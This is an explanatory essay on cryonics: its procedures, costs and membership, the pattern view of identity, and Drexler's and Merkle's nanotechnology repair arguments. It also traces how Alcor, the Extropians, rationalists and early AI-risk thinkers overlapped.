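# Cryonics among Extropians, transhumanists, rationalists and AI-risk thinkers

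## What is cryonics, and who are the groups that took it up?

Cryonics is the preservation of a person at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched the idea with *The Prospect of Immortality*, which first appeared in 1962 and which Doubleday published in 1964. He reasoned that because chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures and medicine keeps improving, a frozen body could be kept until doctors knew how to repair the freezing damage and cure whatever had killed the patient. The first preservation followed in 1967, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. Mainstream scientists have mostly been sceptical, and some call the practice quackery.

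Few people ever signed up for cryonics, but it found a following in a handful of overlapping groups, many of them Californian and later mostly online. These were theorists of molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, the Extropians in the 1990s, and, after 2000, the rationalist community and the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

### What happens when someone signs up

Signing up for cryonics means completing a contract and arranging the money for it. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an Arizona non-profit, counts people as members only once they have done both, and lists everyone else separately. In a survey summarized by the Cryonics Society, only about 55% of respondents had fully signed up, even though they came largely from cryonics forums.

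The Alcor contract sets a minimum sum that the member must provide. Alcor's *FAQ* explains that members can also name conditions under which they would not want the procedure. *RE Alcor Lifetime Membership. Is it worth it?*, on the forum LessWrong, says that the papers need a notary or two witnesses, and that the new member then receives a medical bracelet and necklace to wear at all times. Legally, the body goes to the organization as an anatomical donation.

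Preservation at Alcor costs about $200,000, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death* (2023). The Cryonics Institute, which Ettinger founded in Michigan in 1976, charges under $30,000, although transport and a standby team can bring the total above $100,000. Many members pay through life insurance. When a member dies, Alcor puts much of the money in a trust that pays for storage. Providers have a reason to want the money in advance. Some early groups relied on relatives to keep paying, and Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) recounts that two early organizations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

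The procedure can begin only after a doctor has pronounced the patient dead, and from then on speed matters. At Alcor, a standby team may have waited near the patient for up to a week. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team moves the body to an ice bath and replaces the blood with an organ-preserving solution, and staff at the Arizona facility then pump in cryoprotectants, chemicals that keep ice crystals from forming. They cool the body to −196°C and store it in a tank of liquid nitrogen. Some members choose to have only the head or brain preserved, which is cheaper. The body of a member who dies suddenly or far from any team may decay for hours before cooling starts, so Alcor advises terminally ill members to move to the Phoenix area.

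With enough cryoprotectant, tissue sets into a glass-like solid instead of freezing, a process called vitrification. In pig kidneys, Alcor's researchers get excellent results about 40% of the time and small ice crystals in the rest, according to newsletter extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*. A kidney is much easier to vitrify than a whole person. Organs can also crack during cooling because different tissues shrink at different rates. The Berlin company Tomorrow Bio has built a system to store whole bodies at about −140°C to reduce this cracking, the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* reported in September 2026.

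No one has ever revived a preserved person, and no cryonics organization knows how to. Revival would require technology that does not exist.

By October 2026 the world's cryonics facilities held 740 people, 566 of them in the United States and 109 in Russia, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия занимает второе место в мире по числу крионированных пациентов* (2026). RIA Novosti took the count from a newspaper interview with Igor Artyukhov, a co-founder of the Russian provider KrioRus, so it comes from inside the industry. The American figure looks about right, since the comparison site CryoComparisons lists 248 people at Alcor and 268 at the Cryonics Institute, which leaves about 50 for smaller providers.

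Living members are harder to count. In a July 2024 newsletter, the economist Robin Hanson put the number signed up worldwide at about 4,000 (reproduced in Clark, 2024, *Fwd: Cryonics Chances*). The figures in the table come from a report by the president of the Cryonics Institute (2024), Bloomberg Businessweek (for Alcor) and Tomorrow Bio's website.

| Provider | Members | People preserved | Date of count |
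|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics Institute (Michigan) | 2,255 | 264 | 1 December 2024 |
| Alcor (Arizona) | about 1,500 | more than 200 | December 2023 |
| Tomorrow Bio (Berlin) | more than 1,000 | 20 | September 2026 |

The three rows add up to somewhat under 5,000. That total is rough because the dates differ and, as Alcor warns, membership figures from other organizations can be misleading. Even so, fewer than one person in a million worldwide has signed up.

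### Why a preserved brain might be worth keeping

Part of the appeal of cryonics depends on the pattern view of identity, which holds that a person survives if the right pattern of information survives, whatever it is made of. On this view, memories and character consist in which brain cells connect to which, and how strongly. This physical arrangement does not vanish when the heart stops. According to LessWrong's *Cryonics*, most of the brain's information is still there at the moment of legal death, and molecular nanotechnology or brain emulation might one day recover the person from it. Death would then be final only when nobody could infer the arrangement any more, a point called information-theoretic death.

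Hanson thinks it would probably be enough to save the shape and position of each brain cell, including the long thin parts that touch other cells, along with the densities of two dozen chemicals that identify types of cell and connection. He suspects that even 95% of the connections and half a dozen chemicals would be enough.

Cryonicists who hold the pattern view judge damage by whether someone could later work out where the cells originally were, whereas a transplant surgeon needs the cells to be alive. John Clark, who forwarded Hanson's newsletter and had argued the same point on the Extropian mailing list in 2013, writes that his only concern is whether the information stays intact in his "3 pounds of grey goo".

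Clark backs this up with a calculation. Smooth flow moves things about in a way that one could in principle trace backwards, while turbulent flow scrambles them beyond recovery. Which of the two occurs depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = LDV / N,

where L is the size of the thing of interest, D the density of the fluid, V its speed and N its viscosity. For a cell in water Clark takes L as 10⁻⁶ metres, D as 10³ kilograms per cubic metre, N as 0.001 newton-seconds per square metre and, very generously, V as one metre per second. The result is about 1, and turbulence starts somewhere above 2,000. Freezing should therefore push the parts of a brain around without stirring them. The estimate is sound as far as it goes, but it covers only mechanical mixing. It leaves out diffusion, and it leaves out the chemical breakdown that begins before anyone has started to cool the body.

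The pattern view matters more for revival by uploading than for revival by repair. If future machines repaired the original brain in place, even someone who thinks that a person is a particular living body could regard the result as a recovery. In Bostrom's outline of uploading, technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing it or taking it apart with tiny machines, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a model of that network on a powerful computer. None of the original brain need remain, so only someone who identifies the person with the pattern can call this survival.

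Critics of the pattern view point out that a scan that can be run once can be run twice, and the two people this produces cannot both be the one who died. Its defenders tend to reply that having the same atoms doesn't matter, and Clark says he can't imagine what advantage it would bring. Transhumanists have never agreed about this. Bostrom noted in 2005 that they disagreed on whether an uploaded person would have survived, and in January 2026 a LessWrong member posted another essay on why "your clone isn't you".

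The choice of method depends on the same question. Hanson and Clark both favour chemical fixation, which locks proteins in place with chemical bonds. The company Nectome has built on this method. Hanson thinks fixed brains could be stored at close to room temperature, so an organization's bankruptcy would not endanger them. Fixation makes the original tissue harder to restart, but this hardly bothers Hanson because he expects emulation to be the first form of revival to work.

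### The groups and where they met

Cryonics attracted libertarians before any of these groups existed. Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded Alcor in California in 1972, and for about two years it had five members. In a passage Perry quotes in *An Institutional History of Alcor*, the Chamberlains recalled that it recruited mainly among libertarians from 1972 to 1976. Nearly the whole team for Alcor's first preservation, of Fred's father in 1976, came from the Free Enterprise Institute, a Los Angeles lecture business whose founder taught that cryonics would be part of the future society.

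Nanotechnology theorists became involved in 1986, when Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of machines that would build things molecule by molecule. That year he also founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson, then his wife, to prepare the world for such machines. Ettinger had already imagined "huge surgeon-machines" restoring frozen brains over decades or centuries, and Drexler's proposal supplied a mechanism. The two fields remained connected. At a 2007 conference on responsible nanotechnology, the journalist Wendy Grossman met several people who had signed up for cryonics, and an organizer told her that molecular tools were essential for repairing "whole-body frostbite", as she recalls in The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* (2026).

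Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a figurative opposite of entropy. More, who had moved to California from Britain and changed his name from Max O'Connor, wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. His own version at first leaned clearly libertarian, with "spontaneous order" among its principles. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list mattered most. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. He remembers Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko and Hal Finney as some of its more thoughtful regulars. Bostrom was part of the movement himself, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more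 academic tone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, also posted to the Extropians list. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build a superhuman AI, but over the next few years its work turned mainly to the danger of building one badly. He also started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the highest level on his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. The list was for people who no longer needed persuading about nanotechnology and wanted to talk about what lay beyond it.

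The rationalists formed around two blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, a new community site where any member could write. LessWrong's index of posts on cryonics starts with a Yudkowsky post from October 2007, when he was still writing on Overcoming Bias, and runs into 2026. His post "Normal Cryonics", from January 2010, drew 964 comments.

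Of these groups, the AI-risk thinkers have the least clear starting date. Their first institution, the Singularity Institute, is older than either blog, but it was very small for years and found much of its audience through them. Bostrom reached academic readers through his work at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. By then the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

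The four groups have always overlapped. Hanson was a regular on the Extropians list in the 1990s, helped to start Overcoming Bias, and in 2024 was still wondering why cryonics had so few customers. In 2018 a donor gave Alcor $5 million in cryptocurrency in memory of Finney, who had been an Extropian, and the LessWrong post announcing the gift called Finney a LessWronger.

### Descent, temperament or argument

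These groups may share an interest in cryonics because the same few people moved from one mailing list to the next and brought their interests with them, while newcomers picked up cronyics with the rest of the local culture. If this fully explains the shared interest, it should be strongest among those closest to the old lists and should decline as more people come to AI safety by other routes.

Or the same kind of person may be drawn to both subjects. Alcor's recruiting supports this, since it attracted libertarians in the 1970s, more than a decade before *Extropy* existed. So does the typical Tomorrow Bio customer, whom the company's co-founder described to Fortune (2024) as healthy, aged 30 to 40, more likely male than female and working in technology. That profile is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because such people are also the most likely to have read LessWrong.

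A shared argument would give people reasons both to sign up for cryonics and to worry about AI, whoever their friends are. The argument is that a mind is a pattern in the brain, that technology will become enormously more powerful, and that a small chance of a very large gain is worth paying for. Clark reasons this way when he says he would have no interest in cryonics without nanotechnology. People moved by the argument should also change their minds when a premise changes, for instance when they come to expect superintelligence within a few years.

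## How did nanotechnology tie Alcor to the circles that later worried about AI?

As a student, Eric Drexler wondered whether high pressure could let a body cool without freezing. He learned that pressure does damage of its own, and decided that cryonicists were "probably a bunch of crazies". Years later, while studying the molecular machinery of cells, he realized that similar artificial machines might repair frozen tissue. He then found Ettinger's book in the MIT library and learned that Ettinger had already suggested repairing cells molecule by molecule.

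Drexler told this story in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk at the Lake Tahoe Life Extension Festival on 25 May 1985. Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, printed it that winter. In the talk, he made a technical case for reviving frozen people and warned that the same technology could matter more in war than nuclear weapons.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler based his argument on what living cells already do. Laboratories could make DNA to order and put it into bacteria, which then built whatever protein it specified. Proteins can act as moving parts. Some bacteria, for example, swim with a propeller driven by a reversible motor. Proteins can also assemble themselves, as the protein parts of one virus do when they form working viruses in a test tube. Molecular machines are therefore possible, and engineers who learned to design proteins could build new ones.

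In 1985 nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold. Drexler thought biochemists were confusing this problem with designing a protein that folds predictably. A natural protein only has to fold correctly, so evolution does nothing to make its folding easy to predict, but an engineer can pick a protein that strongly favours one shape. Drexler cited a forecast that designing proteins from scratch would take ten to fifteen years. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.

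In the next, much bigger step, protein machines would hold reactive molecules in place so that bonds formed only where the designer wanted them. They could then build tougher machines, some as hard as diamond. Drexler called these "assemblers" and expected them to make almost any stable arrangement of atoms, including copies of themselves. One assembler might multiply into a ton of assemblers in a day or so. No one has built an assembler, and this is still the weakest part of the argument.

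A growing cell can follow its built-in program, but a repair machine inside a damaged cell must recognize a complicated pattern, identify what is wrong and select a repair. Drexler therefore needed computers that would fit inside cells. He proposed mechanical computers that would send signals by pushing and pulling rods of carbon atoms about three angstroms thick. The wires on computer chips were then about three microns wide, or 10⁴ times as thick, so the mechanical computers could be smaller by a factor of 10¹² in volume. On this estimate, a human cell has room for about a million processors like the one in an Apple Macintosh.

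For the other tasks he pointed to biology, where white blood cells move through tissue and viruses enter cells. Antibodies recognize particular molecules, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and cells put them together. Drexler concluded that machines directed by computers could repair cells, even frozen ones. Each comparison makes one task plausible, but none shows that a machine could do them all together in a frozen brain, and Drexler said he was only sketching the case.

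He would want his own preservation contract to tell the staff to wait for good repair machines and not to wake him as "a very sick mammal". He also noted that chemical cross-links, which harm a living body, would help hold a stored one in place. This is the reasoning behind the fixation methods that Hanson and Clark favour.

### Recruits and dangers

Drexler advised cryonicists to win people over indirectly, through nanotechnology. He thought people had good evolutionary reasons not to waste effort on avoiding death, since it had always been inevitable, and that they resisted anyone who asked them directly whether they wanted to live. People who came to nanotechnology for the computers, the spacecraft or the military questions would discover that long life followed from the same ideas. He had seen this happen at MIT, where members of his nanotechnology study group became "intellectually convinced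 immortalists, as a side effect". He told his audience to let these other interests draw people in and then "reap the resulting harvest of interest in cryonics".

The dangers took up much of the question period. Self-copying machines could serve as programmable germs, and Drexler expected a race as urgent as the Manhattan Project, with unprecedented power going to whoever succeeded first. In 1982 he had noticed that a new instrument, the scanning tunnelling microscope, might be a shortcut to assemblers, but he had said nothing because he wanted the technology to come later. He did not want to stop the work altogether, since "less pleasant governments" would carry on, but he hoped for time to design safeguards and build institutions. He also expected that by the time repair machines existed, automated engineering systems would work about a million times faster than human engineers.

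Cryonics made it easier for him to accept delay. He argued that nanotechnology could save lives before it existed, because people who understood it would sign up for cryonics and could then wait for it.

*Engines of Creation*, which Drexler was trying to finish that month, covers both the hope of reviving preserved patients and the dangers of replicators and AI. Its chapter on biostasis, "A Door to the Future", describes a patient whose heart has stopped and whom doctors preserve until repair machines exist. Drexler judges a preservation method by whether it keeps the brain structures that hold memory and personality. Two chapters later he warns that replicators and thinking machines threaten human life, and that a state which controlled them might no longer need its people. Readers interested in one subject could therefore learn about the other. One Alcor director dates his interest in cryonics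 to the summer of 1990, when he read the book together with *The Society of Mind* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

### Information-theoretic death

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto who had helped to invent public-key cryptography, added calculations to Drexler's sketch. His paper "Molecular Repair of the Brain" filled 24 pages of Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, in October 1989, and the editors believed it was the first detailed study of the computation that such repair would take. A shorter version, *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), appeared in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, and Merkle (1994) published an expanded one in *Cryonics*.

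His best-known contribution is the definition of information-theoretic death, the point at which no one could recover memory and personality from the brain, even in principle. In *Information-Theoretic Death* he compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but its disk still holds the data. Dissolving the computer in acid would destroy the data, as cremation destroys the information in a person's brain.

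Merkle wanted a definition of death that would not change whenever medicine improved. Doctors' criteria depend on whether present medicine can revive a patient, and patients whom doctors would have given up on a century ago now recover. Merkle's criterion depends only on the laws of physics, so he acknowledges that he would have to revise it if time travel proved possible. Cryonicists have largely adopted it, according to Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death*, and Yudkowsky later based his case for cryonics on the same idea.

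The definition leaves open when this kind of death happens. Merkle's evidence that it takes at least a few hours came from research on brains without blood flow. In one study, doctors tried to pump fixative into the brains of five patients within half an hour of death. Two brains were in excellent structural condition. In two others, pressure inside the skull kept the fixative out, and the fifth patient had already lost about four-fifths of the brain tissue to a fluid-filled cavity. In another study, researchers cut off the blood supply to the brains of 143 cats for an hour at body temperature. Major electrical activity returned in half of them, and one cat lived for another year with only minor problems.

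Merkle wrote that such evidence "supports but does not prove" his view. The fixative could not enter two brains, and cryonics could face the same problem because cryoprotectant has to travel through the same blood vessels.

He also argued that memory is too robust for freezing to erase. One estimate put the capacity of human long-term memory at only 10⁹ bits. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which would be about a million for every bit. But the same paper quotes a rival estimate of one bit per synapse, which would leave no synapses to spare. Even if the first estimate is right, the extra synapses don't necessarily hold spare copies.

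### A plan for rebuilding a brain

Merkle considered sending repair machines into the brain, as Drexler had proposed, but spent most of his effort on a cruder plan he called off-board repair. Machines would repeatedly split the frozen brain until the pieces were small enough to analyse, then record the type, position and orientation of every major molecule in a database. A computer would edit the database to remove the damage, and other machines would rebuild the brain from the result. A molecular "filing cabinet" could store the original atoms for anyone who wanted the same ones back.

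He did not expect anyone to do it this way. He reasoned that if a simple, wasteful method would work, then repair is possible, and future engineers will presumably find a better method. Drexler called this style of reasoning exploratory engineering. As an example of its success, Merkle cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out from Newton's laws that rockets built in stages could reach the moon, decades before anyone could build one.

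To find out how many machines the job would take, Merkle counted molecules. A brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes. A cell needs about ten seconds to build a protein, so he allowed a machine 100 seconds to analyse, repair and move one, and one second for each lipid:

(1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds.

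To finish in 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines. Together they would weigh between 5 and 53 grams.

The database would hold about 10²⁵ bits, at roughly 50 bits per molecule. Merkle estimated that very cheap solar cells on desert land could power the computing with 10¹⁵ joules for under $10,000. At 10⁻²² joules per logic operation, that is enough for 10³⁷ operations, or 10¹² for every bit in the database. He compared this to ten trillion human brains working for three years. That would be enough to assign one full-time analyst to each cube of brain five microns across, which is smaller than a typical cell.

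The figure of 10³⁷ is how much computation Merkle thought would be affordable. He had no algorithm for working out the healthy state of a badly damaged brain, so he could not say how much computation that would need. His energy figure is also optimistic. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so his computers would have to avoid erasing bits almost entirely. But even if every operation erased a bit, the bill would rise only about thirtyfold, to some $300,000. The plan could still work despite large errors of this kind, but not if assemblers are impossible or the information is lost before anyone scans the brain.

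### The brain as a coded message

At the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, Merkle addressed the problem of damaged information in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, which compared a frozen brain to an encrypted message. The healthy brain is the original text, freezing scrambles it, and whoever revives the patient has to break the code. He advised caution about calling a brain unreadable, because codes that experts thought unbreakable, such as the German Enigma, had been broken.

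His main example was a cipher machine with rotors, discs whose internal wiring swaps each letter for another. Three rotors with unknown wiring allow (26!)³ possibilities, nearly 10⁸⁰, which is far too many to try one by one, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how wrong it is. The codebreaker instead starts with a table that makes every connection equally likely, deciphers the message with it, and then makes one connection slightly more likely. If this makes the letter frequencies in the result more uneven, as they are in English, where "e" is far more common than "b", the guess has improved. Codebreakers had used this method on three-rotor machines in the late 1970s with a rather small computer.

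A scan of a damaged brain might not show which of two cells a nerve fibre had reached. Merkle proposed giving each possibility a probability, simulating the circuit, and adjusting the probabilities until the circuit behaved as it should. Scientists know roughly how the visual system, for example, should respond to a line or a spot of light. He wrote that the method fails if the damage is so bad that no adjustment improves the simulation even slightly.

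The visual system is a favourable case because it does much the same job in everyone. Nobody knows in advance what a dead person's memories should look like, so the check is weakest for the brain wiring that makes someone a particular person. The result might be a brain that works well but has the wrong memories.

In February 2000, Hal Finney raised a different objection to the comparison. He pointed out that the designers of a cipher deliberately keep all the information in the message, whereas chemical reactions tend to increase disorder. Hanson (2000), in *RE: Why Cryonics*, doubted that this objection was coherent, because the underlying physics is reversible. Six days later, in the same email thread, Eugene Leitl called Merkle's account of frozen nerve tissue "entirely incorrect" and accused him of ignoring the way real processes lose energy to their surroundings. But Merkle had conceded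 that reversibility strictly holds only in a closed system, and had compared random heat from outside to an unknown key. Finney's question therefore remains open, since some information leaves the brain and an analogy cannot show whether enough of it stays behind.

### Fahy against Merkle

Gregory Fahy, a cryobiologist who was trying to vitrify kidneys, had already criticized the 1989 version of the repair plan. In *Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1991), he praised Merkle's effort but wrote that it failed "in a number of basic ways". *Cryonics* published the critique in February 1991, Merkle's reply in May and a rejoinder in June.

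Fahy's main objection was about chemistry. Merkle wanted to work at around the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196°C, so that nothing would decay during years of repair. But making and breaking chemical bonds takes energy, which molecules in a warm cell get from heat, and at that temperature there is far too little. Machines would have to tear molecules apart or slam them together, and Fahy doubted that they could do this with any precision. Even turning ice into a glassy solid at that temperature, which involves no chemical reaction, takes about 15,000 atmospheres of pressure.

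Merkle replied that some reactions need almost no heat. A radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron, reacts with nearly anything it touches. A tool with a radical at its tip could pull a chosen hydrogen atom off each of two molecules, and the exposed ends would bond once a machine held them together. Experimenters had also already reached pressures of 1.7 million atmospheres.

In "Still No Cigar" (*Cryonics*, June 1991), Fahy replied that he knew radicals could react in the cold, but that Merkle had not shown that they could do everything ordinary chemistry does, or how a machine would break one chosen bond in a molecule such as cholesterol. Fahy had the stronger argument, because Merkle had shown only that some chemistry would work, and a brain needs a great deal more.

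They also argued about how to warm the rebuilt brain. Fahy noted that healthy tissue contains liquid water and no cryoprotectant, so a brain rebuilt that way in the cold would fill with ice as it warmed. Merkle had suggested heating it too fast for ice to form. Fahy calculated that the tissue would then expand at 18,000 kilometres an hour. Merkle denied that the tissue would explode, but accepted that an idea of Fahy's was better, which was to build cryoprotectant into the frozen brain and warm it slowly.

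Merkle thought that Fahy had misunderstood the plan. Fahy had listed kinds of damage, such as shrunken cells and torn nerve fibres, that machines could not easily mend in the cold. Off-board repair would not require them to, because the brain would already be in pieces and repair would mean editing the database, much as someone deletes a word in a text editor without scraping ink off paper. This answers the objection, but it turns repair into reconstruction, and the patient has to believe that a person can survive being taken apart.

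Fahy called the filing cabinet "absurd". He argued that rebuilding a whole brain had to be harder than repairing the damaged parts, and said he had omitted it from his first critique out of politeness. He still proposed his own method of repair by nanotechnology in *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991), which appeared in Alcor's new handbook. In it, machines first replace the ice with a repair network while the brain is still very cold. They fix the larger damage between about −100 and −30°C, and leave most work inside the cells until the brain is warmer, when the cells' own repair systems can help.

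One of the plan's toughest critics was also writing repair scenarios for Alcor. The criticism seems to have improved Merkle's paper, since the 1994 version covers radical chemistry and several ways to warm a rebuilt brain safely. Neither man said much about Fahy's shortest objection, that tissue that has lost more function has usually lost more structure as well. If that is right, ordinary tests of whether tissue still works, which Merkle had called irrelevant, are also evidence of how much someone could infer from a future scan.

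### Who was involved with Alcor, and when

The table lists each person's earliest known involvement with Alcor or its magazine, based on documents from the time or later statements by Alcor.

| Person | Earliest documented involvement | Signed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Talk printed in *Cryonics*, December 1985 | Unconfirmed |
| Eric Geislinger and Jane Talisman | Transcribed Drexler's talk, 1985 | Unconfirmed |
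| Ralph Merkle | Paper in *Cryonics*, October 1989 | Yes, date unconfirmed |
| Keith Henson | Column in *Cryonics* by June 1991 | Unconfirmed |
| Marvin Minsky | Received a new member's bracelet, 1997 | Yes, apparently in 1997 |

Geislinger and Talisman ran the magazine *Claustrophobia*, where Drexler's talk first appeared. In the December 1985 issue of *Cryonics*, Alcor's editors thanked them for the transcript. By June 1991 they were production editors of *Cryonics* and had put together the handbook that contained Fahy's repair scenario. That month's issue has a letter from Max More and a column by Henson, who was working out how to use nanotechnology to give each of ten billion people ten metres of beach. Henson had co-founded the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement.

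Merkle had a personal stake by then. The June issue reprints a report that he exclaimed "The health department is trying to kill me!" at a Christmas party, while California's health department was fighting Alcor in court. According to Justin Mullins's *A very cool way to raise the dead*, Merkle later told delegates at a nanotechnology conference that he had signed up. He wore the Alcor bracelet and also became an Alcor director.

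Minsky is the clearest direct link to AI research. He co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and supervised Drexler's doctorate. According to Alcor's 2016 statement on Minsky, Drexler gave him the bracelet in a public ceremony at Extro-3, an Extropian conference, in 1997. Minsky looked forward to intelligent machines more than he feared them. He expected that people would upload their minds and that AI descendants would spread through the universe, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer and Transhumanist Marvin Minsky Dies at Age 88*.

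Minsky died in Boston on 24 January 2016, and it has not been confirmed whether Alcor preserved him. Alcor issued its statement in response to speculation about this, but did not confirm it. Reason wrote only that preservation was likely. A wiki article, *Marvin Minsky*, states as fact that Alcor preserved him, but cites Alcor's case summary for an unnamed "Patient 144", a member whose death Alcor learned of on 25 January 2016. The date is suggestive but doesn't identify the patient.

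### Alcor and the Foresight Institute

Merkle did more than anyone to connect Alcor with Drexler's Foresight Institute. He published an article on the capacity of human memory in the institute's newsletter in 1988, a year before his first repair paper. He chaired its fourth and fifth conferences on molecular nanotechnology, according to his biography, *Ralph C. Merkle*, and won its Feynman Prize for theory in 1998. At the Extropian conference, he also cited a show of hands among about 150 people at Foresight's 1993 meeting. Almost all of them expected a general ability to build molecular structures, and more than half expected it within 20 to 40 years. People who attend a nanotechnology conference are likely to be optimistic about nanotechnology, so the vote is better evidence of what this circle believed than of what would happen.

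Alcor's ties to nanotechnology researchers lasted into the late 2010s. In 2016 *Cryonics* interviewed Robert Freitas, Merkle's partner in a project to design a nanoscale factory, about using nanotechnology to revive patients. In 2018 Merkle was still writing about revival for the magazine and sat on its editorial board. People from Alcor also went to Extropian meetings. *Cryonics* reported in 1994 that five of them had to leave that year's conference early because a member needed to be preserved.

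### What each side gained, and a complaint

Cryonicists had the idea of molecular repair without Drexler's help. *Cryonics* for January 1985, four months before the Lake Tahoe talk, mentions a forthcoming Alcor monograph on repairing cells by molecular engineering. Drexler and Merkle gave Alcor a detailed answer to the charge that freezing does irreversible damage. They had reached it independently and had scientific careers outside cryonics. Alcor soon used that kind of answer in public. In November 1985 its president, Mike Federowicz, told readers of an Orange County newspaper that molecular engineering would arrive because the economic and military incentives were so strong.

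In return, the nanotechnologists got readers who would work through 24 pages of calculations, and critics like Fahy who knew what freezing does to tissue. They also got an audience with a lasting interest in the dangers, because anyone who hopes a technology will revive them has reason to care whether it causes a catastrophe first. Drexler's answers at Lake Tahoe already included much of what people later said about AI, including the race between states and the hope that institutions could be ready in time.

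Some cryonicists have complained that faith in future repair became an excuse for poor preservation. This is plausible, because if damage counts only when no future technology could undo it, a provider can always hope that a bad case is recoverable, and nobody today can prove otherwise. A 2016 article in *Cryonics* defended this standard and accused scientific critics of "repair denialism". Merkle wanted both better freezing and better repair, but he also told Fahy that computer analysis should succeed "under remarkably bad circumstances". In *Will Cryonics Work?* he puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, under certain assumptions.

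The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth thinks brain preservation deserves serious research. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he writes that companies' published case reports often show far worse results than laboratories get with tissue they prepare for study. He wishes the companies would stop selling preservation until they have shown in animals that their methods keep the fine structure of the whole brain intact.

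## What did cryonics mean to the Extropians?

Max More was a cryonicist before there were any Extropians. He signed up with Alcor in the mid-1980s, while a student at Oxford. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), an Observer cover story, reported that he was the first person in Europe to do so. He also founded an English cryonics organization, which according to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) started out as Mizar and became Alcor-UK. *Extropy* came after he had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy.

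As a teenager in Bristol, More had discovered science fiction, libertarianism and life extension. He told McClellan that they "seemed to share a common theme of overcoming limits". These limits included gravity, death and government. Extropianism turned this theme into a philosophy, and cryonics was one of the few things it promoted that people could already buy.

### More's answer to boredom

By 1991 More was writing a column called "Immortalist Philosophy" for Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*. In the February issue he replied to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who had argued that people should be glad to die eventually because an endless life would lose its meaning. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is 342 years old but looks 42, thanks to a serum. Everything that could happen to someone like her has already happened, and she is so bored that she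 refuses the next dose and dies.

Williams argues that if Makropulos keeps the same character, she will run out of things that interest her. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear whether she has reason to want the future of the person she becomes.

More thought that both halves were wrong. People would not run out of interests, because there is no limit to the art, games, friendships and technology they could invent. He thought Makropulos was a poor example, since she had learned nothing in three centuries. More also expected to change greatly by the year 5220 but still be the same person, because each stage of his life would cause and explain the next, and some of his basic values would last a long time.

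This is a good answer to the claim that great change amounts to death, but it is less convincing on whether More has reason to want that distant future. He accepted that his values and goals might change massively, so the chain of causes could lead to someone whose life he would now think pointless.

His account suits cryonics well because it requires a chain of causes but not an unbroken life. If the structure of a preserved brain gives the revived person their memories and character, decades in storage need not break that chain. More's 1995 doctoral thesis, "The Diachronic Self", was also about how a person lasts through change.

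### Running Alcor

More led Alcor from about 2011 to about 2020. The 2013 anthology on transhumanism that he edited with his wife, Vita-More, lists him as president and chief executive, and he was still writing the chief executive's update for *Cryonics* in mid-2016. He later commented on the Roots of Progress newsletter that he had run the leading cryonics organization "for a decade", giving this as an example of the practical work that Extropians went on to do without using the name.

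He had no more success than his predecessors in explaining why so few people joined. In CMAJ (2012), a Canadian medical journal, he noted that many bizarre ideas attract large followings without any evidence, while Alcor had fewer than 1,000 members after 40 years. Alcor had 1,397 members at the end of 2021, roughly 40% more than a decade earlier.

### Cryonics in Extropian doctrine

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) was the movement's main statement of belief. Version 2.6 listed five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members remembered them by the phrase "Best do it so!", formed from their initials.

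More discussed cryonics under self-transformation, writing that Extropians would examine any plausible way of conquering death, including "interim measures like biostasis". Uploading was a long-term possibility, so cryonics was a stopgap for people who died before something better arrived. The reading list at the end included two books by Ettinger and an introduction to cryonics, and *Engines of Creation* was among the ten books for beginners.

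More did not derive the case for cryonics from the principles, but it is easy to do. Boundless expansion included "an unlimited lifespan", which gives anyone who accepts it a reason to try whatever might prevent permanent death. Self-transformation meant judging risks for oneself and taking responsibility for the result, so an Extropian did not need to wait for doctors to approve of cryonics.

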